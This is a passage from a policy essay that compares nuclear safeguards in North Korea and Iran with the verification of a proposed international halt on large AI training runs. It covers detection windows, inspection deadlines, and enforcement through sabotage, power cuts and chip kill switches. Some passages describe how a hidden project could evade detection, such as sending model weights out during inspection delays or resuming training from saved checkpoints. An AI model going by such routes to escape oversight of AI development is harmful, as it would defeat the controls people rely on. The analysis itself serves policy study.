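Cochran points out that the one-month goal in the first row is too long. If a state took plutonium metal the day after an inspection and the inspectors came back a month later, the bomb parts could have been ready for about three weeks. The conversion time looks realistic, since Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a shorter goal wouldn't be enough, because it takes longer than ten days for IAEA staff to write a report, the agency's board to consider it, and the UN Security Council to agree on a response. Cochran adds that inspectors visit less often than the goals require, because money is short and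 some states resist.

Centrifuges leave less time to stop a violation. Older enrichment plants took months to reach full production after a change, while centrifuge plants take hours. A state that expelled the inspectors could therefore quickly switch a declared plant from making reactor fuel to making weapons uranium.

A small hidden plant could also start with declared reactor fuel. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By Cochran's figures, one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium, but only about 900 from reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, if the operator is willing to waste some of the fuel. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need 13 months with natural uranium and about two months with reactor fuel, which is far less than the one-year goal. The plant would draw under 100 kilowatts, about as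 much as 100 H100 chips.

Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants. More frequent inspections reveal a diversion sooner, but others have more time to respond if the state is further from a bomb.

### Finding out after the explosion

The test-ban network gives no warning of a test, because its sensors have nothing to record until the bomb explodes. Its reports are still useful, because a weapons program usually needs more than one test. North Korea carried out six in eleven years, and other governments had time to respond after each. Repeated tests also make up for imperfect sensors. If a network had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting each test, it would have a 98 percent chance of detecting at least one of six.

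The CTBTO cannot stop the next test. Once the treaty is in force, its members could suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and take the case to the United Nations. Until then, they can only use the monitoring data to support their own responses.

### North Korea after the inspectors' discovery

Other governments had 14 years of warning about North Korea, from 1992, when the IAEA discovered that the country's declaration was false, to its first nuclear test in 2006. After North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993, the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. The IAEA can also withhold technical help and suspend a member's privileges, but North Korea left the agency on 13 June 1994.

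The United States considered bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon and then negotiated. Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze and guard about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. The main reactor remained off for eight years.

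The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after US officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT with immediate effect, and extracted the plutonium from the rods. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first nuclear test, but five more tests followed. Scher and colleagues cite the case in MIRI's draft and acknowledge that the consequences did not stop North Korea.

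The last IAEA inspectors left North Korea in 2009, but the agency still sees a lot in satellite images. It watched an extension go up at Yongbyon between mid-September and late October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In April, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, estimated that the country had a few dozen warheads (The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*). When IAEA members passed a resolution of concern in September, the North Korean leader's sister called the country's nuclear status "absolute" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026)).

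Better detection would probably have changed little in North Korea's case. Other governments knew about its plutonium program early, but short of war, they found no lasting response that its leaders considered worse than giving up the bomb.

### Iran from the first referral to the war

The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. Some governments also used sabotage. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it together.

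In 2015 Iran accepted closer monitoring and limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. The negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the deal, to be about a year.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored US sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding them the next year. In February 2021 it also stopped allowing much of the deal's extra monitoring, and as of May 2025 the IAEA had not checked Iran's heavy-water plant since that month (IAEA, 2025).

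By 17 May 2025, Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, almost 50 percent more than in February, according to Fortune (2025). Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. *Iran Now Has Enough Enriched Uranium for 10 Nuclear Weapons* (Norman, 2025) reports that US officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in less than two weeks. This breakout time had fallen from a year to less than the IAEA's one-month goal for detection.

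On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and on 13 June Israel attacked. The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, and they lasted until 24 June. Israel had prepared its attack long before the finding, so the timing doesn't show that the finding caused the war. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran when the strikes began (IAEA, 2025). Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day. They never went, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

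Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed to new inspection procedures in September 2025 but canceled them in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The 2015 deal had included a "snapback" clause that could be used until October 2025 to restore UN sanctions, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. European governments used it shortly before the deadline, though Russia and China dispute the sanctions' validity.

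Inspectors did return to most of the undamaged sites, but according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), the IAEA stopped this work after a second war began on 28 February 2026. From then until mid-November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. That is about ten significant quantities, and under the goals above inspectors should check it every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. The IAEA therefore can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, though the gap in inspections doesn't prove that it has.

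In September 2026 the IAEA's board again referred Iran to the Security Council. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Russia and China voted against putting the matter on the Council's agenda. They lost because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, but either could veto new sanctions. So the IAEA can't compel Iran to admit inspectors, and the Council might not do so either.

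### Did monitoring fail in Iran?

While the first war was still going on, Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI until 2024, wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, and yet "bombs are still falling". Brundage favors a similar agency for AI and thinks chip supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But even an agency whose findings everyone believes can't decide what to do about a state that rejects the rules.

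Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. In AI, an agency might track the ten largest data centers and still not learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed an effort to automate AI research.

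The counterargument is that monitoring delayed an Iranian bomb by years. Inspectors first visited Natanz in 2003, and Iran had still not tested a bomb when the second war began 23 years later. For several of those years, the 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from a bomb, and inspectors could confirm this. Shortly before the strikes, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* still called for a new deal that would reduce Iran's enrichment and restore intrusive monitoring. Brundage concedes that the 2015 deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived.

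Both views fit the evidence. The deal broke down because the United States left it, not because inspectors missed a violation. Monitoring's share of the delay is harder to judge, because sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own caution also contributed. The strikes had mixed results too. Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But the strikes left the agency unable to say where the most dangerous material was.

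Delay would be more useful under an AI ban than it was against Iran's nuclear program, where it left the underlying conflict unresolved. MIRI wants a halt so that researchers have time to learn how to make advanced AI safe.

### How much warning a training run would give

Brundage thinks breakout times in AI could be as short as hours or even seconds for some specific but important changes. The most dangerous activities might also take months, and nobody knows yet. For a large forbidden training run, other governments would have several chances to notice before the model was finished:

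| Stage | What others might notice | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting chips | Sales records that don't match declarations | Stop deliveries, demand an explanation |
| Preparing the site | Construction, cooling equipment, a new power line | Inspect before the chips start work |
| Training | Power use, missing logs, a report from an employee | Cut the power, seize the chips, sabotage the run |
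| Storing the finished model | A leak or a whistleblower | Seize the copies they know about |
| Using the model | Unexplained cyberattacks or sudden technical advances | Look for the hardware, strengthen defenses |

Catching a violation while the site is being built leaves the most time to stop it, since building a large site takes months. Once training starts, the warning time depends on the gap between MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and the amount of training compute that makes a model dangerous. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit within hours but need nearly eight months to reach 10^27 FLOP. If the dangerous amount is 10^27 FLOP today and better algorithms reduce it by a factor of 3 a year, the warning time would shrink from nearly eight months to about three weeks in a little over two years.

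MIRI's draft sets deadlines with this speed in mind. A state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. A party can also ask for a challenge inspection, and if the draft's Executive Council approves it, the host has 24 hours to open the site. The explanation and the wait for access would take six days, even if the council decided instantly. In that time, a site with 10,000 H100s could perform about two and a half times the computation the draft allows for a training run.

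The council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Other parties may watch the site during the 24 hours and search people and vehicles leaving it, but that wouldn't stop someone from sending the model weights out over the internet.

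Attribution could also take time. Seismologists can usually place an explosion within one country, but Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their draft would hold all three states responsible for preventing the work on their territory, so inspectors could act against the chips before anyone established who was in charge.

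Stopping a training run partway may not erase its progress, because developers save copies of the weights during training. If someone destroyed the data center after 80 percent of the run, the developer could continue from the last copy wherever enough other chips were available. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on stopping training before anyone has produced a dangerous system. Once copies of such a system exist, the cap on unmonitored chips would mainly limit how many could run at once.

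### Whether one undetected success is enough

A single undetected nuclear test would give a state useful knowledge and perhaps some confidence in its design. The state would still have to produce enough material for an arsenal, build missiles or aircraft to carry the bombs, and probably test again. These steps would give other governments more chances to find out.

MIRI assumes that one model could cause a catastrophe by itself or quickly design better successors. If so, a single undetected training run would matter more, and a monitor could no longer rely on repeated violations to make up for weak detection. A monitor with a 50 percent chance of detecting each event would almost certainly detect at least one of six tests, but it would miss a single decisive run half the time.

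The assumption may not hold for every run above MIRI's limit. Developers have already trained dozens of models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe of this kind. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, over many models and with a lot of hardware to run them, one hidden run would be more like one small nuclear test. It would give the cheater an advantage, but others would have time to respond.

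Longer training runs are also easier to detect. If inspectors had a 2 percent chance of noticing a run on any given day, independently of other days, they would have a 98 percent chance of noticing one that lasted 200 days, but only a 6 percent chance of noticing one that lasted three days. The most dangerous case is therefore a short run that produces a decisive model, and better algorithms make such a run more likely.

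### Proposed ways to stop a project

Under MIRI's draft, if the Executive Council finds a violation, it can first order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its buildings. That party must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for ending the attack, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterward.

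Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat is essential to deterring violations. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents. Inspections suffered in both cases. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years, and in Iran the IAEA lost track of the enriched uranium. An attack on a data center might do more lasting damage than an attack on centrifuges, since very few countries could replace the chips, but it could also end any chance of learning where the weights had gone.

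Nuclear-armed states would also be hard to threaten. Other governments have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons, but never those in North Korea. An air strike on a data center in the United States or China could start a nuclear war, so the threat of force is more believable against countries without nuclear weapons, which are less likely to lead in AI.

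Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that rivals may deter each other even without a treaty. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each power avoids starting a project that threatens others because it knows they could sabotage it, for example through a cyberattack. The three say they are analyzing this situation, not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses the same idea and describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to destroying data centers or chip factories. The threat of sabotage alone might make states police themselves.

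This approach avoids the delays of a council, because a government could act on its own intelligence as soon as it was convinced. But it depends on detection as much as a treaty does, and there would be fewer inspectors to supply evidence or correct mistakes. A government that wrongly suspected a rival might sabotage a legal project and provoke retaliation. The owners of a small hidden site would also be hard to deter, since they could reasonably hope to go undetected.

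Cutting the power is quicker and less violent, at least where inspectors already have access. At a hidden site, somebody would have to persuade the host government or attack the power supply. Cutting off new chips takes much longer to work because the chips already in place keep running, so it would be more useful for preventing the next project than for stopping a training run that lasts weeks.

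Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could also need regular permission from several countries to keep working, which the others would withhold if a state broke the agreement. North Korea's sudden exit from the NPT shows why such options might be attractive. The draft requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and to have its AI chips removed or disabled before it leaves, but a state determined to leave could ignore those rules more easily than it could bypass controls built into its chips.

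Nuclear inspectors have never had a remote off switch for centrifuges or reactors. A switch built into AI chips could stop a training run before it finished, without an attack. But each side would have to accept that its rival could shut down much of its computing in a crisis, or that hackers might find a way to. The switch also wouldn't work on older chips made without it, which a hidden project would probably use.
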